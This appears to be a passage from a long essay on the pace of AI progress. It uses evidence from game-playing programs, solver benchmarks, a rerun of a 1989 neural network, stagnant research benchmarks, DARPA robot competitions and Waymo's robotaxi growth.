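Steady progress can seem sudden when people notice only one event. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, programs were as good as the weakest human players by 1957, and on the SSDF's ratings the best program overtook the best human in 2006, about half a century later. Most people noticed only IBM's Deep Blue beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a single match doesn't prove that the computer had the higher rating.

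In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and the number needed for an even game measures the gap in skill. Grace estimated that programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Results from the Ing Challenge, an annual contest between the best program and strong young players, show less even progress. The handicap a program needed to win fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, but did not fall at all over one three-year stretch. Grace's records end in 2013, before programs built on deep networks beat the champions, so they don't show whether the old pace continued.

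### Old programs on new machines

A cleaner way to separate the effects of software and hardware is to run old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) did this for the satisfiability problem (SAT) in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. A SAT problem is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "A or B must be true" and "A and C can't both be true". The program has to find values that meet every condition, or prove none exist.

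The old solvers dated from 1996 to 2003 and the new ones from 2016 to 2019. The researchers ran three old and three new solvers on both a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz processor and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table counts a problem as solved if at least one of the three solvers solved it.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Three old solvers | 87 | 124 |
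| Three new solvers | 124 | 198 |

Twenty years of better hardware added 37 solved problems, and so did twenty years of better software. Together they added 111, which is 37 more than the sum of the separate gains, so a third of the improvement can't be credited to either one alone. The true gain may be larger, since the combined total of 198 is almost the maximum. Judged individually, the new solvers do slightly better, averaging 94 problems on the old computer against 80 for the old solvers on the new one.

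Fichte and colleagues caution that the result might differ with other problems or solvers. They had to pick problems the old programs had some chance of solving, and the new solvers may be at a disadvantage on old machines. MapleSat19, which won a major SAT contest in 2019, did worst of the three new solvers on the 1999 computer. The researchers suspect its programmers had tuned it for modern hardware.

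Not all of the progress on SAT was gradual. Until the late 1990s, the main method was to set the variables one by one and back up whenever two conditions clashed. Newer solvers also record what caused each clash, so that they never repeat the same mistake. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has written solvers of both types in a uniform style to make them easy to compare. On the 1999 computer, the older type solved 6 problems and the newer type 31. On the 2019 computer, they solved 4 and 98. Faster hardware did not help the older type by itself, although that type solved 45 problems when another program simplified them first. A single advance in the 1990s thus made the later hardware far more useful.

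A similar study covers the software that companies use for planning. A linear program is the problem of finding the best plan, such as the cheapest way to supply a chain of shops, when all the costs and limits are simple sums. In a mixed integer program, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to send, and this makes the problem much harder.

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared the best solvers from the start and end of that period. Hardware became about 20 times as fast. Better algorithms added a factor of about 9 for linear programs and about 50 for mixed integer programs, for total speedups of about 180 and 1,000 times. Measured in doublings of speed, algorithms contributed about 70% as much as hardware for linear programs and 130% as much for mixed integer programs, which broadly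 matches Grace's results.

These averages understate the change because they can't properly include problems that the old solvers never finished. One standard collection had 149 problems that no old solver could finish within 24 hours. According to Koch and colleagues, a better algorithm usually makes a hard problem solvable first, then better algorithms and hardware both cut the time, and once the problem is easy, only hardware makes much difference. In 2008, nobody could solve zib03, a linear program with 29 million variables. Solving it took 139 days in 2009 and 16.5 hours about ten years later.

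Progress on a single problem can be abrupt while the average over many problems rises smoothly. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), an OpenAI study, gives this as part of the reason gains in linear programming looked so steady over 21 years. It also notes that the benchmark's designer ran Gurobi, a company that sells solvers, and had an incentive to show large gains. If progress in AI averages out in the same way, its long-run trend could be smooth despite many sudden successes on particular tasks.

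The direction of progress in these programs is much more certain than the speed. Grace's estimate that mixed integer solvers doubled in speed each year relies largely on versions of one product, CPLEX, from 1991 to 2007. Sixteen doublings would make the last version about 65,000 times as fast as the first, yet Koch and colleagues cite a direct comparison of the two that found an average speedup of 68-fold. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) repeats an estimate of a 780,000-fold speedup from 1991 to 2015.

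Much of this disagreement probably comes from problems that the older program couldn't finish. If testers stop it after eight hours, they count the problem as taking eight hours in their average, even if the program would have needed a year. Koch and colleagues warn that testers could produce any speedup they liked by including more such problems and allowing more time.

Solvers have continued to improve. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) attributes this to decades of small improvements rather than to any single technique. It also reports growing use of graphics chips, which none of the leading solvers used in 2020.

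### Old ideas and a network from 1989

*Lecture 18* (Finn and Anari, 2020), a set of university course slides, gives the usual dates for the main ideas behind deep learning. Backpropagation, which works backwards from a network's error to find how much each number in the network contributed to it, goes back to Paul Werbos in 1974 and became popular in 1986. A convolutional network checks every position in an image for the same small patterns, so it can recognise a shape wherever it appears. Kunihiko Fukushima built an early version in 1980, and Yann LeCun trained one with backpropagation in 1989. Long short-term memory (LSTM), a network that reads a sequence step by step and learns what to remember, dates from 1997.

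In a 2013 email that Grace quotes, LeCun said that AlexNet's method was "my good old convolutional net" with a few tricks. He credited its success to very efficient use of graphics chips, which let the team train a network in about a week and try many variations. LeCun had reason to stress the continuity with his own work, but the dates support his claim. Some important ideas are newer, though, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which dates from 2017.

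In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested how much the newer ideas add. He rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network, which read handwritten digits from postal codes. It had fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers and learned from 7,291 small images. Training had taken three days on a 1989 workstation but took about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop, roughly 3,000 times as fast. He then added modern methods one after another.

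| Version | Error on new digits |
|---|---|
| The 1989 design, as Karpathy rebuilt it | 4.09% |
| + a modern formula for measuring error in training | 4.38% |
| + a modern procedure for adjusting the network's numbers | 3.59% |
| + copies of the images shifted by up to one pixel | 2.19% |
| + randomly switching off parts of the network in training, and simpler units | 1.59% |
| The 1989 design with seven times as many images | 2.74% |
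| All of the modern methods and seven times as many images | 1.25% |

Modern methods alone removed about 60% of the errors without making the network larger or slower to use. But they made training take almost four times as long, so in 1989 it would have taken nearly twelve days. More data alone removed a third of the errors. After that, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements, and he concluded that reducing errors much further would require a larger network and therefore more computing power.

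The experiment has some limits. The original images are apparently lost, so Karpathy used similar ones from a later collection, and his starting error was slightly below the 5.0% that LeCun's group reported. He also knew in advance which methods had worked. But such a small network can't show the value of methods developed to make very large ones trainable, so 60% probably understates what 33 years of research achieved.

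Karpathy was struck by how little the basic approach had changed since 1989. This is good evidence that deep learning grew out of steady work, but weaker evidence that capability grew steadily. Someone in 1989 who knew every modern trick could have built a better digit reader, but not AlexNet. Modern image networks have about a million times as many adjustable numbers as the 1989 digit reader, and Karpathy estimated that they learn from about 100 million times as much image data.

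### What the long records leave out

The records of steady gains come from narrow programs, so anyone who thinks generality is what matters will give them little weight. Factoring and physics simulation are not AI by any usual definition, and the solvers are borderline. According to Communications of the ACM, AI textbooks did not cover optimisation work from economics and operations research before the mid-1990s, although AI researchers had long worked on similar problems.

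Grace's findings on machine learning are a bigger problem for the steady view, because machine learning is the part of her survey closest to today's AI. Programs that work out the grammar of a sentence improved from 60–77% accuracy in 1989 to 90% in 1992, but had reached only 93.2% by 2008. The tests differ, so these figures are only roughly comparable. The computer scientist Ernest Davis told Grace's colleague Chris Hallquist that a 1979 program extracted facts from news stories with about 40% accuracy, and that he thought the accuracy of the best systems 35 years later was in the mid-60s percent range. He also thought software for language and vision tended to level off well below human ability.

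The methods that now dominate AI grew out of fields that seemed to be slowing down when Grace wrote. AI Impacts later noted in its summary of her report that machine learning had generally progressed faster since then. Part of the slowdown may have come from measuring progress in percentage points. Grace argued that one more percentage point of accuracy is much more useful in translation software that is already 90% accurate than in software that is 30% accurate. But if she is right, the rapid early gains were also less useful than they seemed.

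Some fields did stand still while researchers kept reporting improvements. Yang, Lu and colleagues studied programs that search documents and rank the results in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019). They gathered 109 papers, nearly all published between 2005 and 2018, that reported scores on the same test from 2004. The maximum score is 1, and programs score higher when they rank relevant documents nearer the top. The best entry in the 2004 competition had scored 0.333, and only six of the 109 papers beat it. The highest score, 0.369, dated from 2009.

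Researchers could keep claiming progress because they compared their methods with weak alternatives. In a third of the papers, the baseline scored lower than the median entry from 2004. Yang and colleagues then took a well-tuned older method and used five neural networks to reorder its results. Only one network raised the score significantly, from 0.303 to 0.315 in one version of the test. None of the five was trained on the large records of users' clicks that search companies own, so commercial search engines may have improved more.

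Kevin Musgrave of Cornell University and colleagues found much the same in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020). Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, which is useful for finding pictures of the same product or person. Researchers had proposed many formulas for measuring the network's errors during training, and many papers claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of an early one, the contrastive loss. The old and new formulas performed about the same when Musgrave's team implemented them equally well. Most papers had copied low accuracy figures for the old formulas from earlier papers.

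According to a news summary published by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, there had been no real improvement since 2006 in the formulas used for image search. Better networks and more images could still have made image search more accurate.

The same summary describes a comparison of 81 methods for trimming unneeded connections from neural networks, which found no clear gain over ten years. It also cites a study of seven neural networks that recommend films and similar products, in which six failed to beat simpler, older methods that had been properly tuned.

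These studies weaken the idea that AI progressed everywhere at an even pace. They count equally against the claim that deep learning brought progress everywhere, since much of the stagnation came after 2012. They also show why the solver experiments, in which Fichte's and Koch's teams reran the old programs themselves, are better evidence than a chart of published scores. In metric learning, the apparent progress disappeared when someone reran the old methods.

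### Slow and steady, or steadily exponential

"Steady progress" can mean two very different things. It can mean that a field adds about the same amount of ability every year, as when Hanson says that AI has covered a small part of the distance to human level without noticeable acceleration. It can also mean that something grows by the same percentage every year. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil are known for arguing from this second kind of growth. They expected computing power to keep growing exponentially and concluded that machines would match people in the first half of this century.

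Suppose a field has covered 10% of the distance to some goal in twenty years. If it keeps adding the same amount each year, it needs another 180 years. If the distance covered doubles every five years, it needs about 17 more. Both forecasts assume that nothing unusual happens.

The same record can show steady or accelerating progress, depending on the measure. Grace wrote that "Progress that is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by some other". Chess ratings, for example, have risen in a straight line, but the odds of beating a fixed opponent have doubled about every two and a half years, which is exponential growth.

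The exponential growth that Moravec and Kurzweil relied on was in computing power, and capability need not grow in the same way. In chess, ratings rose in a straight line as computers became exponentially faster and programs improved. In Go, Grace found that each doubling of computing power added around 100 points at first and then progressively less. She also cites two studies of speech recognition in which the error rate fell by about the same number of percentage points each time the training data was multiplied by a given factor. The speech researcher Roger Moore extrapolated from such results and estimated that a system would need between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recorded speech to make no errors. A forecast based on the growth of computing power therefore also needs an estimate of how much capability each doubling adds, and in these three fields each doubling added a constant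 amount at best.

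## Robot competitions from 2004 to 2015

The robot races of 2005 and 2007 are the obvious evidence against the claim that AI made no progress before 2011. How strong that evidence is depends on what was new about the races, since cars had already steered themselves over much longer distances in 1995. In a similar contest in 2015, many robots still struggled with a door handle.

### Two long drives in 1995

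In November 1995, Ernst Dickmanns's group at the Bundeswehr University in Munich sent a converted passenger car called VaMP to Odense, Denmark. Its program picked out edges, such as lane markings, in black-and-white camera images and used them to control steering and speed. Dyna-Vision's *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, on a website about the group's work, reports that the car drove itself for more than 1,600 km, usually at 80 to 130 km/h, and very rarely strayed more than 20 cm from the middle of its lane. The longest uninterrupted stretch was about 160 km.

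VaMP could not see behind itself, so a safety driver decided when to make each of its more than 400 lane changes, which the car then carried out. On an empty motorway the car reached 180 km/h, but at that speed the driver had to watch for distant obstacles. The group's main conclusion was that its next system should be able to detect its own errors.

Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University had made a longer trip that July, called "No Hands Across America". According to the university's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015), their program RALPH steered a minivan for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego. RALPH found the middle of the lane from whatever the camera showed, including markings, ruts and the car ahead. The researchers took the wheel when low sun or shadows interfered with it, or when a newly paved road had no markings.

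However, RALPH only steered, while people worked the accelerator and brake. Dyna-Vision stresses this difference and describes the Munich drive as partly a response to the American one. At the time, Pomerleau expected fully autonomous driving to take another 10 to 20 years.

### Two desert races

Both cars in 1995 had someone ready to take over. DARPA, the American defence research agency formerly called ARPA, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could cross a desert in less than ten hours with nobody on board. Two hours before the start, each team received a file with the route's GPS coordinates, width and speed limits. Nobody could help the vehicles once the race began.

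Fifteen vehicles qualified for the first race, held in the Mojave desert in March 2004. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm went farthest, covering 7.3 miles of the roughly 150-mile course before it left the road at a hairpin bend and got stuck on an embankment. Some vehicles followed their coordinates accurately but failed to detect obstacles, while others kept detecting obstacles that did not exist.

DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race in October 2005, over a different course of 132 miles. Twenty-three vehicles started and five finished. Stanford University's Stanley won in 6 hours 54 minutes, Sandstorm took 7 hours 5 minutes, and two others finished within the time limit. The fifth, a 30,000-pound truck, took almost 13 hours. All but one vehicle got further than the best vehicle of 2004, though the median distance was only 26 miles. A loose wire stopped one vehicle, dust on the sensors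 another, and software bugs several more.

In some ways the race was easier than ordinary driving. The file of coordinates gave each vehicle its route, and there was no other traffic. When one vehicle caught up with another, officials stopped the slower one so the faster one could pass it like any other fixed obstacle.

### How Stanley worked

Stanley was a Volkswagen Touareg with five laser scanners and a camera on its roof. DARPA had told the teams that an ordinary pickup truck could drive the whole course, so the Stanford team treated the race as a software problem. In *Stanley*, Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) describe the roughly thirty programs that ran in parallel on the car's computers.

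The software's first task was to estimate the car's position, speed and tilt. A hundred times a second, it combined readings from GPS, motion sensors and the wheels using a Kalman filter, which weights each reading by how reliable it is.

The software then had to find ground that the car could drive on. Each laser measured the distance to 181 points along a line across the ground ahead, and as the car moved, these lines built up a three-dimensional picture. The software divided the ground into small squares. In the simplest version, it marked a square as an obstacle if two nearby points differed in height by more than a set amount. It marked other squares as drivable if they had readings and unknown if they had none.

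This simple rule worked badly. The lasers pointed at ground up to 30 metres ahead, so an error of less than half a degree in the estimated tilt could make a flat road look like a wall. With a threshold of 15 cm, the rule marked 12.6% of drivable ground as obstacles. The team noticed that these false height differences grew with the time between two measurements, because the tilt error drifted. Stanley therefore used a test based on probability, and marked an obstacle only if

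P(|Z₁ − Z₂| > δ) > α

Here Z₁ and Z₂ are the heights of the two points, δ is the height threshold, and α is the probability required, for example 5%. The software modeled the variance of the height difference as growing in proportion to the time between the two measurements, so a given difference was stronger evidence of an obstacle when the measurements were almost simultaneous than when they were further apart in time.

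The team used human driving to set δ, α and the assumed size of the errors. A person drove the car over clear ground, and the software labelled the strip under the car as drivable and a strip on either side as obstacles. It then adjusted one setting at a time, kept any change that made its map match the labels better, and tried smaller changes when no change helped. The labels were crude because much of the ground beside the track was also flat, but on new data the share of drivable ground that the software marked as obstacles fell from 12.6% to 0.002%.

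The lasers could detect obstacles only up to about 22 metres away, which was far enough for driving at 25 mph. Stanley would need to reach an estimated 35 mph to complete the course, so the team used the camera to look further ahead. The software took a patch of ground that the lasers had found to be clear, found it in the camera image, and grouped its colours into a few clusters. It then treated other parts of the image as road if they had similar colours and connected to the patch. This often worked up to 70 metres ahead.

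The colour clusters changed as the car drove, so the software could adapt from pavement to grass in less than a second without anyone labelling images. But safe ground can also change colour, so the team did not use the camera for steering. If the camera found no clear path for the next 40 metres, the car slowed to 25 mph, a speed at which the lasers had enough range.

Ten times a second, another program compared possible paths to the left and right of a line computed before the race. It penalised paths that hit obstacles, left the permitted corridor or strayed from the middle of the road. A simple formula then steered the car onto the chosen path:

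steering angle = ψ + arctan(kx / u)

ψ is the angle between the path and the direction in which the car points, x is the sideways distance from the path, u is the speed, and k sets how strongly the car corrects itself. If x is small, it shrinks in proportion to e^(−kt), where t is time, so the car loses the same percentage of its error every second.

Stanley drove at the lowest of three recommended speeds. One was based on the speed limits and bends, one came from a program that checked for faults such as a lost GPS signal, and one was based on the slope and roughness of the ground. After a hard jolt, the car slowed down enough to keep the jolts from similar bumps within a set limit, then gradually sped up again. The team chose the limit and how quickly the car sped up again to match a recording of a person driving over rough ground.

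Stanley used machine learning for the obstacle settings, the camera's colour clusters and the two settings for rough ground, and engineers designed the rest by hand, including the steering and the search for a path. Stanley learned very little by later standards. AlexNet, seven years later, had 60 million adjustable numbers. Thrun and colleagues say that the overall design followed common practice, but they credit machine learning and extensive testing with much of the car's success. They estimate that without the camera Stanley would have taken about 7 hours 5 minutes, almost exactly Sandstorm's time. The camera may therefore have decided who won, but it does not explain why several vehicles finished in 2005 when none had come close in 2004.

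### What improved between the two races

The best distance rose 18-fold in nineteen months, from 7.3 miles to 132. The real improvement may have been larger, since the course ended at 132 miles and five vehicles finished it.

Part of the increase could be due to the different course. In 2004 the vehicles reached the sharp bends of Daggett Ridge near the start, while in 2005 the hardest section, a narrow mountain road called Beer Bottle Pass, came at the end. A robot that couldn't handle mountain roads would have driven a few miles of the first course and most of the second. A fair comparison would need the 2005 robots to drive the 2004 course, much as Fichte and colleagues ran new solvers on an old computer.

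But an easier start can't explain how five vehicles also got through Beer Bottle Pass. Stanley drove an average of 66 cm to the right of the mapped corridor's center there, and its designers suspect that following the coordinates exactly would have wrecked it. The second course also had tunnels and more bends, and Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* describes it as harder than the first in some respects. The number of registered teams also rose from 107 to 195, which made a good result more likely.

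Stanford's test records suggest that a year of engineering was the main cause. The average distance between failures serious enough that a human driver had to intervene rose from about one mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005. The last 418 miles of testing before the qualifying event that autumn had no such failures.

A steady improvement in reliability can make success on a long course seem sudden. Suppose that failures happen at random, once every m miles on average. The chance of driving 132 miles without one is then

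P(finish) = e^(−132/m)

With m at 20 miles, as in July 2005, the chance of finishing is about 0.1%. Successive doublings of m raise it to 4%, 19%, 44% and 66%. The 418 miles without a failure make it unlikely that m was below about 140 miles, which would give a 39% chance of finishing. In reality, failures are more common on difficult ground, and Stanford chose where to test. Still, a car that was certain to fail in December could by October have a good chance of finishing without any single breakthrough.

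The methods weren't especially new either. Researchers had been finding roads in camera images since at least the early 1990s, and Pomerleau had already trained a car on human driving. Sandstorm went from 7.3 miles in 2004 to the full course in 2005, and the two Carnegie Mellon vehicles finished within about 20 minutes of Stanley. This suggests that more than one design was good enough once its builders made it reliable. The gain in capability was still real, because no vehicle in 2004 could do what five did the next year.

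### Whether the drives of 1995 were comparable

One reason to doubt that the 2005 race was a breakthrough is that VaMP had driven almost 100 miles without interruption ten years earlier. It drove on public motorways, much faster than Stanley's average of 19 mph, and relied on black-and-white cameras. Stanley had lasers and a list of 2,935 coordinates, and it never had to deal with moving traffic.

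But motorways have clear markings and gentle bends, and a desert track usually has neither. VaMP's safety driver could take over whenever something went wrong, while a similar failure in the desert could end a team's race. VaMP's longest stretch was also about 50 km shorter than the 2005 course. Thrun and colleagues acknowledged that Dickmanns's group, Pomerleau and others had achieved impressive results in traffic. They noted that Stanley could not drive in traffic, and thought nobody had yet made a car reliable enough to do so.

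The 1995 drives therefore show that a computer could already keep a car in its lane on a good road. Driving a long course with nobody on board came ten years later. This fits McCarthy's comment after the desert race, that AI had continued all along, better than the reporter's description of a field re-emerging. Some of what re-emerged was attention; Jochem told Carnegie Mellon University that self-driving was "a headline on the science page" in 1995 but front-page news by 2015.

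People who think most progress came later can also cite the decade before 2004. That year, nine years after computers had steered cars across two continents with safety drivers aboard, the best driverless vehicle managed only 7.3 miles. Any steady progress in those years was not enough to let cars travel as far without a safety driver.

### City traffic in 2007

DARPA's next race, the Urban Challenge, took place in November 2007 on the streets of a closed air force base in California. Vehicles had to complete three missions totalling about 55 miles in under six hours while obeying California's traffic laws. They had to merge into traffic, park, make U-turns and take turns at four-way stops. They shared the streets with rival robots and cars driven by professionals.

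Teams received a map of the road network a day before the race and the order of their checkpoints five minutes before the start. DARPA had planned to admit 20 teams to the final but admitted only 11 because of the danger to people on the course. During the race, it often paused vehicles by remote control when a situation looked unsafe.

Six vehicles finished, four of them within the time limit. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won in 4 hours 10 minutes at an average of about 14 mph, and Stanford's Junior came second. Of the five that did not finish, two hit or nearly hit buildings, two froze at a junction or traffic circle, and one collided with another competing vehicle that was driving the wrong way.

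The best vehicles could therefore handle moving traffic less than two years after Stanley's designers wrote in 2006 that this was the most important unsolved problem. This is stronger evidence of rapid progress than the desert races, because traffic was a new kind of difficulty rather than just a longer drive. But the vehicles drove on a small, closed road network without ordinary drivers or pedestrians. DARPA had chosen the 11 finalists partly for safety, and five of them still failed to finish.

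### Doubts in 2011

At the Berlin Summit on Robotics in July 2011, some leading roboticists wondered whether their field was making progress. Oliver Brock of the Technical University of Berlin asked whether robotics needed a paradigm shift, meaning a change in its basic assumptions like the one that replaced the Earth-centred model of the universe.

Brock began by noting that the designers of the robot Shakey wanted a machine that could function independently in realistic environments in 1966, and that a call for research proposals in 2006 asked for much the same thing. He accepted that Stanley and the Mars rovers were real achievements, but questioned whether such machines were steps towards a robot that could do many tasks or only very good solutions to particular ones.

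Brock considered more computing power, better sensors and machine learning as possible ways forward, but found none clearly best. He called machine learning perhaps the greatest success of the previous decade. But he thought turning camera images into useful movement involved too many possibilities for any learning method to handle unless people also built in knowledge of the problem's structure. He expected this to remain true even after decades of faster computers. AlexNet won the ImageNet contest the following year, though labelling photographs is a much easier problem than the one he had in mind.

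At the same meeting, Vijay Kumar and Matt Mason asked whether roboticists were "even in the game". In 1961, Heinrich Ernst had built a mechanical hand that could find blocks on a table by touch and put them in a box. Fifty years later, DARPA asked six teams to do similar jobs with a modern arm, on a well-lit table with carefully placed sensors.

| Task | Best team's successes | Average time when successful |
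|---|---|---|
| Pick up a flashlight and put it on a sheet of paper | 4 of 5 | 136 seconds |
| Do the same with a bottle | 4 of 5 | 154 seconds |
| Open a door | 2 of 5 | 84 and 274 seconds (two teams tied) |

Half of the teams did not try to open the door or failed to open it. Kumar and Mason thought that these tasks should have been homework for undergraduates by then. They complained that roboticists could measure a robot's speed, force and precision but had almost no way to measure how well it did a job, and so couldn't tell how far the field had come since Ernst.

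This evidence weakens any argument that uses driverless cars to show that robotics or AI as a whole was advancing quickly. Driving mostly requires avoiding contact with objects, while a robot hand has to touch them, and small errors in where and how it does so can change the result completely.

### The disaster robots of 2012 to 2015

DARPA started another contest, the Robotics Challenge, in October 2012. ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* traces it to the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which left areas too toxic for people to enter. DARPA wanted a robot that could work in places built for people, and most of the robots had two arms and two legs.

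At the trials in Florida in December 2013, robots had up to 30 minutes for each of eight tasks, which included climbing a ladder, clearing debris and attaching a hose. Safety ropes kept them from hitting the ground, and people controlled them remotely for most of the work. The Japanese team SCHAFT scored 27 of 32 points, while the South Korean team KAIST scored 8.

The finals took place in California in June 2015. Robots now had one hour to complete the whole course, without power cables or safety ropes. They had to drive a small vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble or debris, and climb four stairs. KAIST won in 44 minutes 28 seconds, and two other teams completed all eight tasks. But the median team completed only four tasks, and four teams scored nothing.

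Many robots fell, and only one, Carnegie Mellon's CHIMP, got up by itself. The others needed people to lift them and usually lost ten minutes as a result. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues looked for the causes in the teams' reports and in videos. They found no evidence that robots fell because they moved too fast. Small differences from practice, such as a slightly longer drill bit or a 4 cm error in the estimated height of the ground, caused some failures. Software bugs caused others, even though teams had tested on copies of the course.

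All the top six teams also made serious operator errors. Atkeson and colleagues, who included members of a team that came seventh, concluded that operators were responsible for the robots' good performance and for many of their failures. Ackerman and Guizzo write in *DARPA Robotics Challenge*, published by IEEE Spectrum, that they had hoped an operator could press one button to make a robot scan the rubble and walk across it. Instead, remote operators studied the robot's camera and laser images and told it exactly where to put each foot.

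Reporters disagreed about whether the finals were a success. Popular Science called the contest a failure by its own standards, because only one of the eight tasks announced in 2012 was kept without being made easier. Robots were supposed to break through a concrete panel, but instead they cut a small hole in a wall. Organizers replaced the industrial ladder with four stairs, and the hose with a switch on one day and a plug held in place by magnets on the other. The author thought his kindergarten-age daughter could have finished the course in about ten minutes.

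Ackerman and Guizzo were more positive. They agreed that the robots were not ready for real disasters and that the course was not too hard, but called the finals "a critical start". They thought these robots were, for such complex machines, more versatile and adaptable than any before them. Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015) also credited the contest with advancing the science of robotics. Knight (2015), in *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA’s Challenge*, saw the robots' trouble with doorknobs as a sign of how hard it would be to automate homes and workplaces.

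These verdicts differ mostly in what they compare the robots with. The finals were a disappointment compared with human performance or DARPA's first plan, but an advance over earlier robots. They are weaker evidence about AI than the driving contests in one important way, because people did much of the perceiving and planning in 2015, whereas software did all the driving in 2005 and 2007. Even a perfect run in the finals would have reflected the operators' skill as well as the robot's software.

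Popular Science also reports a more hopeful comparison by Boris Sofman, who ran a robotics company. He thought the finals resembled the failed race of 2004, which came only three years before robots drove in city traffic. But the robots of 2015 had to learn to work without their operators as well as become reliable, whereas the cars of 2004 already drove themselves.

### Competitions as benchmarks

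The two drives and DARPA's contests differ too much to form a series like the ratings of chess programs.

| Event | Setting | Distance or tasks | Best result | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaMP, 1995 | Motorways | Over 1,600 km | About 160 km without interruption | Safety driver started lane changes and could take over |
| No Hands Across America, 1995 | American highways | 2,850 miles | Computer steered 2,800 miles | People controlled speed and steered for 50 miles |
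| Desert race, 2004 | Desert roads without traffic | About 150 miles | 7.3 miles | None after the start |
| Desert race, 2005 | Desert roads without traffic | 132 miles | 6 h 54 min; five finished | None after the start, except pauses for passing |
| Urban Challenge, 2007 | Closed streets with traffic | About 55 miles | 4 h 10 min; six finished | Officials paused vehicles for safety |
| Robotics Challenge trials, 2013 | Mock disaster site | Eight separate tasks | 27 of 32 points | Mostly remote control; safety ropes |
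| Robotics Challenge finals, 2015 | Mock disaster site | Eight tasks in one hour | All eight in 44 min 28 s | Extensive remote control; people lifted fallen robots |

The organisers changed the task as well as the distance almost every time, so the table can't show a rate of progress. Even the two desert races had different courses. KAIST's rise from 8 points in 2013 to first place in 2015 partly reflects changes to the course, which had stairs instead of a ladder and no longer included a hose.

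The contests have some advantages over results that researchers report about their own work. Anderson, Baltes and Cheng (2011), in *Robotics competitions as benchmarks for AI research*, point out that robots have to be ready on a fixed day and cope with conditions that their designers did not anticipate. Everyone can see when a robot fails, while a researcher may not publish a failed laboratory experiment. In the 2004 race, for example, a video of only Sandstorm's first few miles could have given a very different impression of its abilities.

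The main disadvantage is that teams build robots to win under a particular set of rules. Robot football was supposed to encourage general skills such as planning and teamwork, but Anderson and colleagues found that fast wheels and special kicking devices mattered more than intelligent play in one league. Teams that had invested in these devices could influence the rules and had little reason to ban them. In a 2005 search-and-rescue contest, a robot could score several times for the same victim by detecting it with different sensors, even after a human operator had spotted the victim on camera.

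DARPA's contests also rewarded specialisation. Stanley's radar was very good at detecting large obstacles such as abandoned vehicles, but the team switched it off for the race because it had caused computer faults and they had decided that such obstacles were unlikely on the fast parts of the course. This was sensible for winning a race, but it would be a strange choice for a car meant for general use. In the 2015 contest, robots could cross either uneven blocks or loose debris. Ackerman and Guizzo noticed that legged robots always crossed the blocks and wheeled ones the debris, though a robot in a real disaster might have to cross both.

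Anderson and colleagues suggest making contests broader. They helped design HuroCup, in which a single robot must compete in eight events, including a sprint, an obstacle run and carrying weights over uneven ground. A device that helps in one event is likely to be useless or even a burden in the others. Stronger arms, for example, help with lifting but make a robot more top-heavy. HuroCup also bans human control during events, so its scores are a better measure of a robot's own abilities than those from the 2015 finals.

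## Driverless cars and robots since deep learning

Thirteen years after DARPA's robots drove through mock city traffic, people in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, could hail a taxi with nobody at the wheel. Deep learning took over computer vision in between, so driverless cars are a good way to judge how much deep learning changed. Robots with hands, which did badly in 2011 and 2015, are a harder test.

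### From the 2007 race to paid rides

Google began a self-driving car project in 2009 and recruited leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls riding in one of its cars in 2012, onto a California highway and safely back to the office. AlexNet won the ImageNet contest that year, so the car almost certainly relied on older methods of computer vision.

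Google's cars still carried an engineer who could take over at any time. *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis* reports that the cars had 14 crashes in 2.1 million miles of driving themselves between October 2012 and August 2016. In nine of these, another vehicle ran into the back of a stationary Google car. The record looks good, but we can't tell from it how the cars would have done without the engineer.

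The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. Waymo was slow to remove the person at the wheel. *Autonomous Vehicles and Vulnerable Road-Users* reports that Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles with trained safety drivers in 2019, but only 65,000 miles without one from January 2019 to September 2020. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020. By early 2023 its cars had driven a million miles with nobody at the wheel, and Waymo (2023) counted two collisions on those miles of the kind that people usually report to the police.

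Use then grew quickly. The figures below come from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, and Hong's *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026).

| Date | Weekly rides | Multiple of the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | |
| May 2024 | about 50,000 | 5 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 5 |
| February 2026 | over 400,000 | 1.6 |
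| Later in 2026 | over 500,000 | 1.25 |

In 2025 eWeek calculated that Waymo could reach a million weekly rides by early 2026 if it kept growing at the same rate. Waymo reached less than half that number. Its percentage growth slowed sharply after April 2025, although the number of weekly rides it added each month fell only a little at first, from about 18,000 to about 15,000.

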